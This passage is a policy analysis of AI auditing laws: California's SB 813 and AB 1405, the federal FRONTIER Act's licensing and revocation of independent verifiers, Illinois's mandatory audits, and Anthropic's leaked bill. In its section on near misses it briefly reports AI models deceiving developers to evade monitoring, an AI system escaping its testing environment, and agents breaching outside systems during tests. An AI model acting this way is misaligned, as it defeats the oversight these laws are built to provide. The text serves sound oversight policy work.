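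The Senate Committee on Appropriations warned in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that designating MROs might impose significant costs on the state's Department of Justice. It also expected the presumption to make some trials longer and more complex, with each eight-hour court day costing about $10,500. The committee held the bill on May 23, which stopped it for the year. But the legislative session runs for two years, and McNerney brought the bill back in January 2026 without the presumption.

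The presumption was most likely dropped because it had little support. Consumer groups disliked any liability shield, trade groups opposed the bill even with one, and the shield gave the appropriations committee a reason to expect court costs. The committee passed the bill without the shield, 5–2, on January 22, and the Senate passed it, 31–7, five days later, according to the bill history on CalMatters.

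In the January text, a new eight-member California AI Standards and Safety Commission would take over the attorney general's role, and MROs were renamed IVOs. Commission members could not work for AI developers or directly own shares in them. An applicant's plan now had to propose a definition of an acceptable level of risk, along with measurable targets. Hadfield and Clark reserve the decision about acceptable risk for government, as does Fathom in describing its model. The commission could reject a plan if its definition was too lax but could not rewrite the definition, so applicants would have drafted the public goal and the state could only have approved or rejected it.

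The bill also no longer gave developers much reason to take part. TechNet, quoted in the Senate's floor analysis of January 2026, complained that it "lacks clear incentives". The complaint was accurate, though TechNet had also opposed the bill when it did have a clear incentive. Fathom replied in effect that similar schemes work elsewhere, citing the LEED ratings for green buildings and the Financial Accounting Standards Board. LEED is a reasonable comparison because many builders seek the rating by choice, but the accounting board is a poor one because American securities regulators require public companies to follow its standards.

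### The commission and its cost

By July 2026 McNerney had rewritten the bill again, to work alongside AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill to set up a register of AI auditors. The commission would now write the technical standards itself, whereas in the January version private verifiers would have written them and the state would have reviewed them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes two tiers. Minimum compliance standards would test whether an AI system met California law, and advanced safety standards would test whether it went substantially further. IVOs would be "super-auditors" qualified to apply the advanced tier.

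The commission would now have seven members, and the Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The Assembly's appropriations staff estimated that the continuing cost would probably be tens of millions of dollars, partly because the state would have to hire AI experts to turn stakeholders' advice into standards. This gives some support to Hadfield and Clark's argument that governments struggle to pay for such work, although the estimate covered all AI, so it is a poor guide to what standards for frontier models alone would cost. The state's Department of Technology, which has its own duties under SB 53, warned that two state bodies might issue competing recommendations on the same models.

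On August 24 McNerney removed the commission and both tiers of standards, and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. Two days later he loosened the independence rule, which had barred an IVO from any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it was assessing. The new wording dropped "financial" and allowed the company to pay the IVO. A strict ban on financial dependence might have left nobody to pay for assessments, since the bill offered no public money for them, but dropping it also removed the strongest protection against an IVO relying on one large client.

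On August 30 the Assembly passed the bill 67–6 and the Senate agreed to the changes 37–0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, together with AB 1405. The table shows how much SB 813 had changed.

| Version | Who designates verifiers | Who writes the technical standards | What certification or an audit does in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | MRO | Defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
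| May 2025 | Attorney general | MRO, subject to the attorney general's minimum requirements for its plan | Creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | State commission | IVO, in a plan the commission accepts or rejects | Bill makes no provision |
| July 2026 | State agency, using the commission's criteria | State commission | Counts as relevant evidence |
| Enacted | Government Operations Agency | IVO proposes its own methods when it applies | Counts as relevant evidence |

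### What the enacted law requires

The law, Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide what applicants must submit and to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must publish its requirements and criteria online, next to a statement that the state isn't endorsing any AI system. It must also follow existing auditing standards where practicable and avoid making companies do the same work twice.

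The text on GovBuddy has no equivalent of the earlier requirement to designate at least one verifier, and it sets no deadline for the first designation. An agency could apparently comply by publishing everything on time and then rejecting every applicant.

An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider at least whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable measures for doing so, whether they have enough technical experts, whether they manage conflicts of interest, and whether they are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies "reasonable market rates" but may not accept terms that make the payment, or its size, depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report but doesn't stop a company from hiring a different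 IVO after an unfavorable one.

The definition of an IVO is awkward. An IVO must be an "AI auditor", which the law defines as someone who audits the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. But an IVO's distinguishing feature is supposed to be its ability to assess the risks of the AI itself, and under another clause it need not perform compliance audits to register. It is therefore unclear whether a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities but has never audited internal controls can apply. The designation criteria also refer to AI "in operation", although the most important tests of a frontier model take place before release. Nothing forbids an IVO from running those tests, but the agency will have to settle both points when it writes its rules.

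The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must take account of six kinds of failure:

- failing to follow appropriate standards
- making material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure
- having conflicts of interest that impair independence
- keeping inadequate records
- behaving in a way that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
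- lapses in cybersecurity.

The 2025 versions would also have let the attorney general revoke a designation if new technology made an MRO's methods obsolete, or if a product it had certified caused significant harm. The second ground was the closest the bill came to Hadfield and Clark's central idea, that a private regulator should lose its license when it fails to achieve the public's goal. Its weakness was that even a careful verifier will sometimes certify a product that later hurts someone. The enacted list covers only an IVO's conduct, and the law sets no safety outcome that an IVO's clients must achieve. An IVO that followed its standards honestly while its clients' models grew more dangerous would be unlikely to lose its designation under the list, unless the agency treated the growing danger as evidence of incompetence.

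The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria, and report their findings to the legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This gives industry the formal role that trade groups complained it lacked in 2025.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than twelve months after designation. If the agency takes all the time it is allowed and makes its first designation in 2028, no report will be due before 2029. The report must summarize the IVO's standards and methods. It must also disclose changes to the information in the IVO's application, and changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence. An IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years. Under the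 2025 bill, an MRO would also have had to report the combined results of its assessments, the fixes it had ordered and whether developers had made them. The enacted law requires none of this, so legislators won't necessarily learn what the IVOs' tests found.

Under section 8898.4, nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In 2025, the Consumer Attorneys of California had said that courts already did something close to this.

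News coverage sometimes made the law sound stronger than it is. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", but SB 813 requires no audits. Designation may help an IVO win clients, but it gives it no power that other auditors lack.

The case for such a modest law is that it could prepare for a stronger one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed several California bills that had proposed mandatory AI audits, including an early version of SB 53, and found that none had become law with the requirement intact. Business groups had argued that the AI auditing profession barely existed and that there was no agreed way to decide who was qualified to audit. The committee concluded that this was the main obstacle. SB 813 directly addresses the lack of agreed qualifications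 by requiring the state to define what makes a verifier competent and independent. It does less to build the profession, because experts will found auditing firms only if they expect customers.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the final positions

Opposition shrank as amendments removed the bill's main provisions. A January 2026 analysis still listed the consumer groups and trial lawyers as opponents, but the list may have been out of date, since the analysis also reprinted cost estimates for the deleted presumption. By July, those groups were no longer registered as opponents. The remaining opponents were TechNet, the Chamber of Commerce (which opposed the bill unless it was amended) and a regional business association. The final Senate analysis lists only one opponent, the Business Software Alliance (BSA).

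BSA argued that a state scheme was premature and should have built on international standards and accreditation. It also objected that the law gives weight in court to "identified standards" without defining them, so companies might feel obliged to buy audits that are officially voluntary. BSA is right about the definition. The agency must identify and consider existing standards while it writes its criteria for IVOs, but the law doesn't make clear which of them will count in a lawsuit. The pressure BSA feared is also one of the few reasons the law gives developers to hire an IVO.

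The final analysis lists three supporters: Fathom, Encode and Anthropic. Encode had earlier made its support conditional on the legislature appointing some of the commission's members, and McNerney partly granted this request before the commission was dropped from the bill. Anthropic, which wasn't on the July list, wrote that ordinary audits examine a company's internal controls, whereas IVOs can test advanced models directly and "check the homework" of developers. It called the designation of IVOs a "simple but important step" and said more work remained to ensure that developers are required to have safeguards that independent experts evaluate.

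Anthropic thus endorsed SB 813 as a first stage. In 2024 the company had favored developing third-party testing gradually, through prototypes. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing of powerful models by qualified third parties, and wanted the government to be able to block the release of any that failed. A policy framework Anthropic published at the same time proposed public or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. SB 813 does not require such testing or provide for such funding.

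OpenAI appears on none of the official lists of supporters and opponents of SB 813. It can't have opposed outside audits in general, because it joined Anthropic in publicly supporting SB 315, an Illinois bill that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed that bill in July 2026, two months before California adopted its voluntary scheme.

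## How a government would license, monitor and remove a verifier

California left most of the rules for designating verifiers to a state agency. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, is far more specific and covers a verifier's license from application to revocation. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and Trahan has since released a revised version. The July text would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the licensing rules, decide on applications, receive the verifiers' reports and revoke licenses.

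### Who would need a licensed verifier

The bill sorts frontier developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Under Secretary about serious safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months, would also have to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. Once a year it would hire an outside auditor to check that it had followed the framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but not a license.

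A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need both this audit and a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's other safety practices are good enough. A developer that faithfully applied a lax pass mark would satisfy the auditor, but the IVO should object. The IVO would also assess risks from unreleased models that the developer uses internally.

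The June discussion draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), gave both jobs to licensed IVOs and covered every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July version reserves scarce verifiers for the harder job and the biggest companies, but this leaves the verifiers with fewer potential clients in an already small market.

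King points out that a developer needs an IVO only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a research company with little to sell could spend well over $10 billion without needing one. If its revenue were below $50 million, it would not count as "large" and would also escape the framework and audit requirements. King also objects that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law.

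### Getting the license

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue the licensing rules. A nonprofit that tests whether models can help people make pathogens, for example, could then apply by submitting a plan. The plan would set out the benchmarks, metrics and methods the nonprofit would use to assess a developer, and how it would keep its methods up to date. It would also explain how the nonprofit would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it, name any subcontractors, and describe the qualifications of everyone who would do the work.

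The nonprofit's narrow expertise wouldn't disqualify it, because an IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment. The nonprofit could hire a cybersecurity firm to examine how well the developer protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The firm would have to meet the same requirements on qualifications and conflicts of interest, and the nonprofit would remain responsible for the whole report.

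Before granting the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry, and that "every element" of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". No applicant could meet the second requirement if it were taken literally, because an IVO can find faults and recommend repairs, but only the developer can make them. In practice, the Under Secretary would probably ask whether the applicant's methods would find serious faults and lead to sensible recommendations.

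The June draft required an applicant's plan to be adequate for each category of catastrophic risk. The July bill dropped those words, which would make it easier to license an applicant whose plan was strong on the risk of biological weapons but weak on the risk of models escaping their developer's control. Expert panels might notice the weakness, but their advice would not be binding. The Under Secretary would have to set up procedures for forming these panels, each on particular risks, to advise on granting and revoking licenses, much as Hadfield and Clark's expert group would.

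The July text sets no expiry date for a license. The June draft would have required CAISI, the government's existing AI testing body, to relicense verifiers periodically. Without a renewal date, officials would have to notice for themselves that a verifier's methods had become outdated.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

Everything an IVO does under the bill is based on one benchmark, under which mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

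The benchmark allows more danger from a more valuable model. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits over a year and has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. It would still pass if the chance of disaster were 4%, which would raise the expected loss to $40 billion. A model with the same 1% risk but only $5 billion in expected benefits would fail.

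The benchmark also covers only the total, not what an extra safeguard would achieve. If the developer of the first model could halve the 1% risk by spending $100 million, it would avert $5 billion in expected losses, fifty times the cost. But the model passes without the safeguard, so the IVO could not use the benchmark to demand it. The Under Secretary could partly address this in the separate regulations on what every framework must contain.

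The comparison is also uneven because it counts all of a model's anticipated benefits but counts harms only if a single incident is catastrophic, using the same thresholds for deaths and damage as California's SB 53. If a model contributed to a thousand deaths, each in a separate incident, none of them would count against it.

The greatest practical difficulty is that nobody knows the probability of the loss. One competent verifier might estimate it at 1% and another at 10%, which would raise the expected loss from $10 billion to $100 billion and reverse the verdict. The bill doesn't explain how to compare lives with dollars or who should forecast the benefits, and developers have a strong incentive to forecast large ones. Whether or not a private body should make this trade-off, the test is a poor way to hold verifiers to a common standard. Hadfield and Clark's suggested criterion for biological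 weapons, high confidence that a model isn't vulnerable to misuse, is also vague, but it doesn't require a forecast of the model's economic value.

### Monitoring the developer

A very large developer would have to give its IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. The developer could impose only narrow security and confidentiality rules, and the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on what it had seen. A developer that refused access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. That maximum would be about 22% of revenue for the smallest company in this tier, which would average about $4.6 million a day, and about 2% for a company ten times larger.

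The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. The Under Secretary and the developer would receive each report at the same time, so the developer would have no formal chance to soften it first. Several short deadlines would follow each report.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the corrective actions taken or planned | Developer, to the IVO | 14 days after receiving the report |
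| Give an opinion on whether those actions are adequate | IVO, to the developer | 7 days after receiving the description |
| Send the findings and the IVO's opinion to the government | Developer, to the Under Secretary | 30 days after receiving the report |
| Publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report | Developer | 30 days after receiving the report |
| Report that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds | IVO, to the Under Secretary and the developer | 7 days after reaching that conclusion |
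| Refer an imminent catastrophic risk | IVO, to the Secretary of Commerce | As soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of the determination |

These reporting requirements don't clearly oblige the developer to fix anything. A company could propose a weak repair, receive an opinion that it was inadequate, forward the opinion to the Under Secretary, publish its summary, and still meet every deadline. The bill would penalize the company for a material misrepresentation in its report to the government, but not expressly for leaving a fault in place. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap, although the phrase could also refer to corrective action by the IVO.

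A developer would not need its IVO's approval before releasing a model. It could release a much more capable model the day after receiving a favorable report. The IVO would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that its earlier finding was no longer valid, but by then the public might already be using the model. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to validate an IVO's findings, check whether the developer had made the recommended repairs, or examine a change in risk after an incident or a major modification.

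Only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model. With or without a referral from an IVO, the Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. A developer that violated an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison. An IVO could therefore refer a problem directly to an official with the power to act, which private auditors usually cannot do.

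The trigger for a referral needs better drafting. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, but it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of disaster, and any such risk that exists today is present. On this reading, an IVO would have to refer almost every serious shortfall to the Secretary within 72 hours. Cautious IVOs might well adopt this reading, because they could lose their licenses for failing to make a required referral, whereas the bill sets no penalty for a false alarm.

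### Losing the license

The bill lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a license. Five concern the IVO's own conduct or methods:

- its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- it departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work
- a change compromises its independence from the AI industry
- new technology makes its methods obsolete
- it fails to meet its legal duties as an IVO.

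An independent verification organization (IVO) would also lose its license if the models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. California dropped a similar rule from SB 813.

An IVO could escape this rule by proving that it had identified the relevant fault in a report, that it had recommended adequate corrective action, and that the failure came from the developer's inaction and not from any weakness in the IVO's own work. The June draft had no such exception, so an IVO that warned a client about a broken safeguard could have lost its license because the client ignored the warning. IVOs would have been safest dropping their most dangerous clients, which are the ones that most need an outside check.

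The exception fixes this problem but gives IVOs a reason to list every conceivable fault. Suppose an IVO recommends 60 changes, the developer makes 40 of them, and one of the other 20 turns out to be vital. The IVO might keep its license even though the vital recommendation appeared deep in its report. The Under Secretary could help by writing a rule that requires IVOs to rank faults by severity.

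The rule is so strict that an IVO would have no defense for missing a weakness that nobody yet knew how to detect. But the Under Secretary would first have difficulty making the finding. Because the rule concerns the level of mitigation, officials wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. Nor would a disaster be enough to justify the finding, since a model with an acceptable 1% risk of disaster will occasionally cause one. Officials would have to estimate the risk themselves and compare it with the benefits, as the IVO did.

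Revocation is also mandatory only after the official makes the finding, and an official with few other IVOs to turn to might avoid making it. The June draft would have let CAISI suspend or otherwise discipline a verifier. The July bill includes no penalty milder than revocation and doesn't specify how long a developer would have to replace an IVO that lost its license. The Under Secretary could probably fill both gaps by regulation.

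Nearly all of the deterrence for an IVO would have to come from the threat of losing its license, because it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed while licensed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. The bill also forbids IVOs to knowingly make material misrepresentations, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers. There is a reasonable case for some immunity, since a single judgment after a catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier, and that risk would keep most organizations out of the market.

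### What a clean record would prove

The most natural way to judge IVOs by results would be to see whether their clients cause catastrophes. But if five very large developers operated under licensed IVOs for two years without a catastrophe, that would be very weak evidence that the IVOs were effective.

Five developers over two years make ten developer-years. Assume that each developer-year carries the same chance *p* of a catastrophe, independent of the others. The chance of seeing none is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

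*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If five developers went two years without a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as about 26% per developer-year, the 95% upper bound. At that rate, the five would together cause more than one catastrophe a year on average. Getting the bound down to 1% would take 298 developer-years without a catastrophe, or about sixty years for five developers. In practice it would be even harder to show that the risk is low, because developers release new models all the time, and a clean record with last year's models is weak evidence about this year's.

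Judging one IVO is harder still. An IVO with a single client and two clean years has an upper bound of 78%.

A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence that an IVO is careful. Suppose a careful IVO's clients each have a 0.1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless IVO's clients each have a 1% chance. An official initially thinks an IVO is equally likely to be careful or careless, then sees no catastrophe in ten developer-years. A careful IVO would produce this record 99% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time, so the official should now be 52% confident that the IVO is careful. If there had been a catastrophe, the official should be about 91% confident that the IVO was careless. Outcomes can therefore justify removing a bad IVO, but only after the kind of disaster that the license was meant to prevent.

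This would also weaken the deterrent. If only a catastrophe could expose an IVO's leniency towards a client, the chance of detection would be about 1% a year. It would need to be 10% to deter an IVO from risking a $100 million license for a $10 million client.

### Measuring a verifier's skill

Officials don't have to wait for catastrophes. They could measure how good an IVO is at finding faults, which happens often enough to count.

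**Repeat testing.** The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and that provision doesn't require the same IVO to carry it out. If one IVO finds 12 weaknesses in a developer's safeguards and a second, working separately, finds 10, of which 6 were on the first list, the overlap suggests that the first IVO found about 60% of the weaknesses. That implies roughly 20 in all, and since the two IVOs found 16 different ones, about 4 probably remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by catching, marking and releasing some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both IVOs run the same popular tests, their lists will overlap heavily and the method will overstate the share of weaknesses each one found.

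**Planted faults.** Officials could plant weaknesses in a model, or errors in a developer's records, and see whether an IVO finds them. Catastrophes are too rare to be a useful measure of an IVO's performance, but officials can choose how many faults to plant. If an IVO found all of 60 planted faults, the 95% upper bound on its rate of missing such faults would be about 5%. Getting that result might take weeks, rather than the decades needed to learn as much from catastrophes. The test wouldn't show whether the IVO could find unfamiliar kinds of fault, and an IVO that suspected a test might work harder than usual. The bill doesn't mention planted faults, but the Under Secretary could probably require them through the power to set minimum requirements for assessments.

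**Near misses.** The bill would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The term covers theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Such incidents have already happened. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, cosponsor Erin Houchin noted that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies disclosed more cases in September of AI agents breaching outside systems during tests, including government websites.

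Officials could better judge an IVO by checking whether its last report had warned of the weakness behind each incident at its clients than by counting the incidents. The most honest developers might report the most incidents, so a simple count would penalize their IVOs. If one IVO had foreseen eight of its clients' ten incidents and another had foreseen two of ten, officials would have evidence that the first was better at finding weaknesses.

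The July bill made this harder in one respect. The June draft counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident, but the July definition omits this category. If someone found a way around a model's biological safeguards and no harm followed, the developer might not have to report it. Such near misses would show whether an IVO's tests were any good. The June draft did allow much more time to report, 15 days.

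These methods would show whether an IVO is competent, but not whether a model's risk is below its benefits. Competence is a more realistic thing for a government to license. The Under Secretary could use poor results to find that an IVO's methods were obsolete, or that it wasn't following its plan, without having to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

### The office that would grant the licenses

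Planting convincing faults in a frontier model takes considerable skill, as does judging whether an applicant's tests are adequate. The system therefore depends on what kind of office the Under Secretary would run, which the bill barely describes.

The House of Representatives' June draft gave the job to CAISI, with adequate funding and hiring powers. It authorized $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI charge fees to IVOs and large developers to recover its costs. It also let the Secretary of Commerce hire scientists and engineers outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. Leading AI companies pay much more, but these powers would have made recruitment easier. The $100 million would have had to cover 27 duties, of which running the IVO system was one. Congress would also have had to appropriate the money separately, and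 CAISI's new legal basis would have expired after three years.

The July bill creates the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint, in one line of its definitions. The bill authorizes no funds, grants no special hiring powers and doesn't mention CAISI. Its only fees would cover the cost of registering large developers. Congress could fund the office through the ordinary budget, but nothing in the bill indicates how large an office its sponsors had in mind.

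The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow", but the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of regulations within 180 days. These would cover the minimum contents of frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and the criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. The Under Secretary would also have to set up confidential channels for incident reports in the same period. A new official with no staff would struggle to do this well.

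A delay in licensing would also delay oversight, because a very large developer's duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client. The June draft set the deadline at one year after enactment. If the regulations arrived on the last permitted day and the first license followed three months later, developers would have until 21 months after enactment to hire an IVO, and the first report might not be due until month 27. An underfunded office might never license an IVO, in which case the duty would never begin and the largest developers would have no licensed oversight.

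King thinks CAISI should develop shared methods for measuring AI systems while other officials handle licensing and enforcement, and he wants Congress to invest heavily in it. This division of labor is sensible if the licensing office can call on CAISI's experts when it needs them. Obernolte has pursued the funding separately, and in late June a House committee advanced his bill to put CAISI into law and authorize money for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But a well-funded CAISI would help the Under Secretary only if the two offices worked together, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't require them to.

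Even Hadfield and Clark's design needs a small group of government experts who can tell good testing from bad, but the July bill does not provide for hiring them.

### Where the bill stands

The July bill won over some critics of the June draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by King, had called the draft "net-negative as written" but then described the bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" and asked for improvements in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

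Despite the praise, the U.S. House of Representatives had taken no action on the FRONTIER Act as of September 9 since referring it to two committees on July 23, according to the bill's official history. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, had wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, and hoped to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Instead, Lau and colleagues report that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month, and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

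Trahan then revised the bill. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, reports that the new outline would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, which would at least give the Under Secretary a dedicated office for these duties. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan says the two are still talking (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The revised bill does not override stronger state laws, whereas the July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting.

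It now has two rivals, which differ in how much they would rely on private verifiers. Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing system for the models themselves. It would use IVOs, but developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would not use IVOs and would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release. Its sponsors evidently think the government can build the expertise that Hadfield and Clark doubt it can, though most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

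Any of the three bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so developers will be choosing auditors before Congress has decided who, if anyone, should license them.

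## Mandatory audits and public registers without a license

Illinois has ordered the largest AI developers to hire auditors without deciding who is qualified to do the audits. California is drawing up official lists of auditors, but developers do not have to hire any of them. Requiring developers to undergo audits is therefore separate from government authority over auditors, and a license concerns only that authority.

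That authority comes in degrees. A government can have none, register everyone who does the work, designate the auditors it thinks qualified, or bar anyone without a license from doing it.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit by an auditor the state doesn't approve

Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require a yearly outside audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a large frontier developer by the same thresholds as California's SB 53. From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework. It must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model and, normally every three months, send the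 state's emergency management agency a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

From the same date, the developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer, not the government, checks that the auditor meets these requirements before hiring it.

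The audit also covers only the law's section on frameworks and public reports. The auditor needn't check whether the developer reported critical safety incidents within the required 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section. The auditor must say whether the developer "substantially complied" and must assess its internal controls, but needn't judge whether the framework is any good.

The report must explain the auditor's methods, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, which could remove most of the detail about how well its biological safeguards work. State officials who ask for the report also get it with those redactions. They could presumably obtain more in an investigation, since another provision exempts any unredacted copy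 they hold from public records requests.

Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* lists the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that private citizens can't sue under the law. The audit provisions contain no procedure for disciplining an auditor.

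### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the Illinois law, it would not give government the power to license evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

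They have a good case on both points. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days without going to court first. Under Anthropic's bill, officials would have to persuade a judge while the model might already be in use, and it is hard to prove that harm is "imminent" when a model could help a terrorist whom nobody has identified. The two weaknesses also make each other worse, because the government's best evidence would often be a report from an evaluator whose competence it had no say in judging. Involving a judge could stop officials from blocking a model for political reasons, but a law could let officials act first and give the developer a prompt hearing afterward.

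The bill also looks narrower than Anthropic's June framework, which would have let the government block or delay dangerous deployments, according to Quartz (2026). *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the framework, called for at least one "qualified" independent evaluator. Without a license or some other official test, the developer would be the first to decide who is qualified.

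The leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws. In June, Anthropic (2026) had argued that any override should be narrow, that ambiguity should favor the states, and that compliance with federal rules shouldn't protect a company from liability under state law. After the leak, the company conceded that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That change would address the complaint about state law, but not those about evaluators and the courts.

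### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1405 together with SB 813. From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

Registering is easy because the law requires no examination or minimum experience and doesn't expressly let the agency turn an applicant away. An auditor gives its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any accreditations it holds, a description of its services in 500 words or fewer, and its standard operating procedure. In the procedure, the auditor must name the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes all of this with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

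The rules on conduct are stricter than Illinois's. A registered auditor may not audit its own work, such as a safety process it designed for the client. It may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody may negotiate for a job with the client while taking part in the audit. An earlier version barred auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months afterward, but the final law lets them take one as soon as the audit ends. The team must collectively have the skills the audit requires, and the auditor must keep the evidence for its results for ten years.

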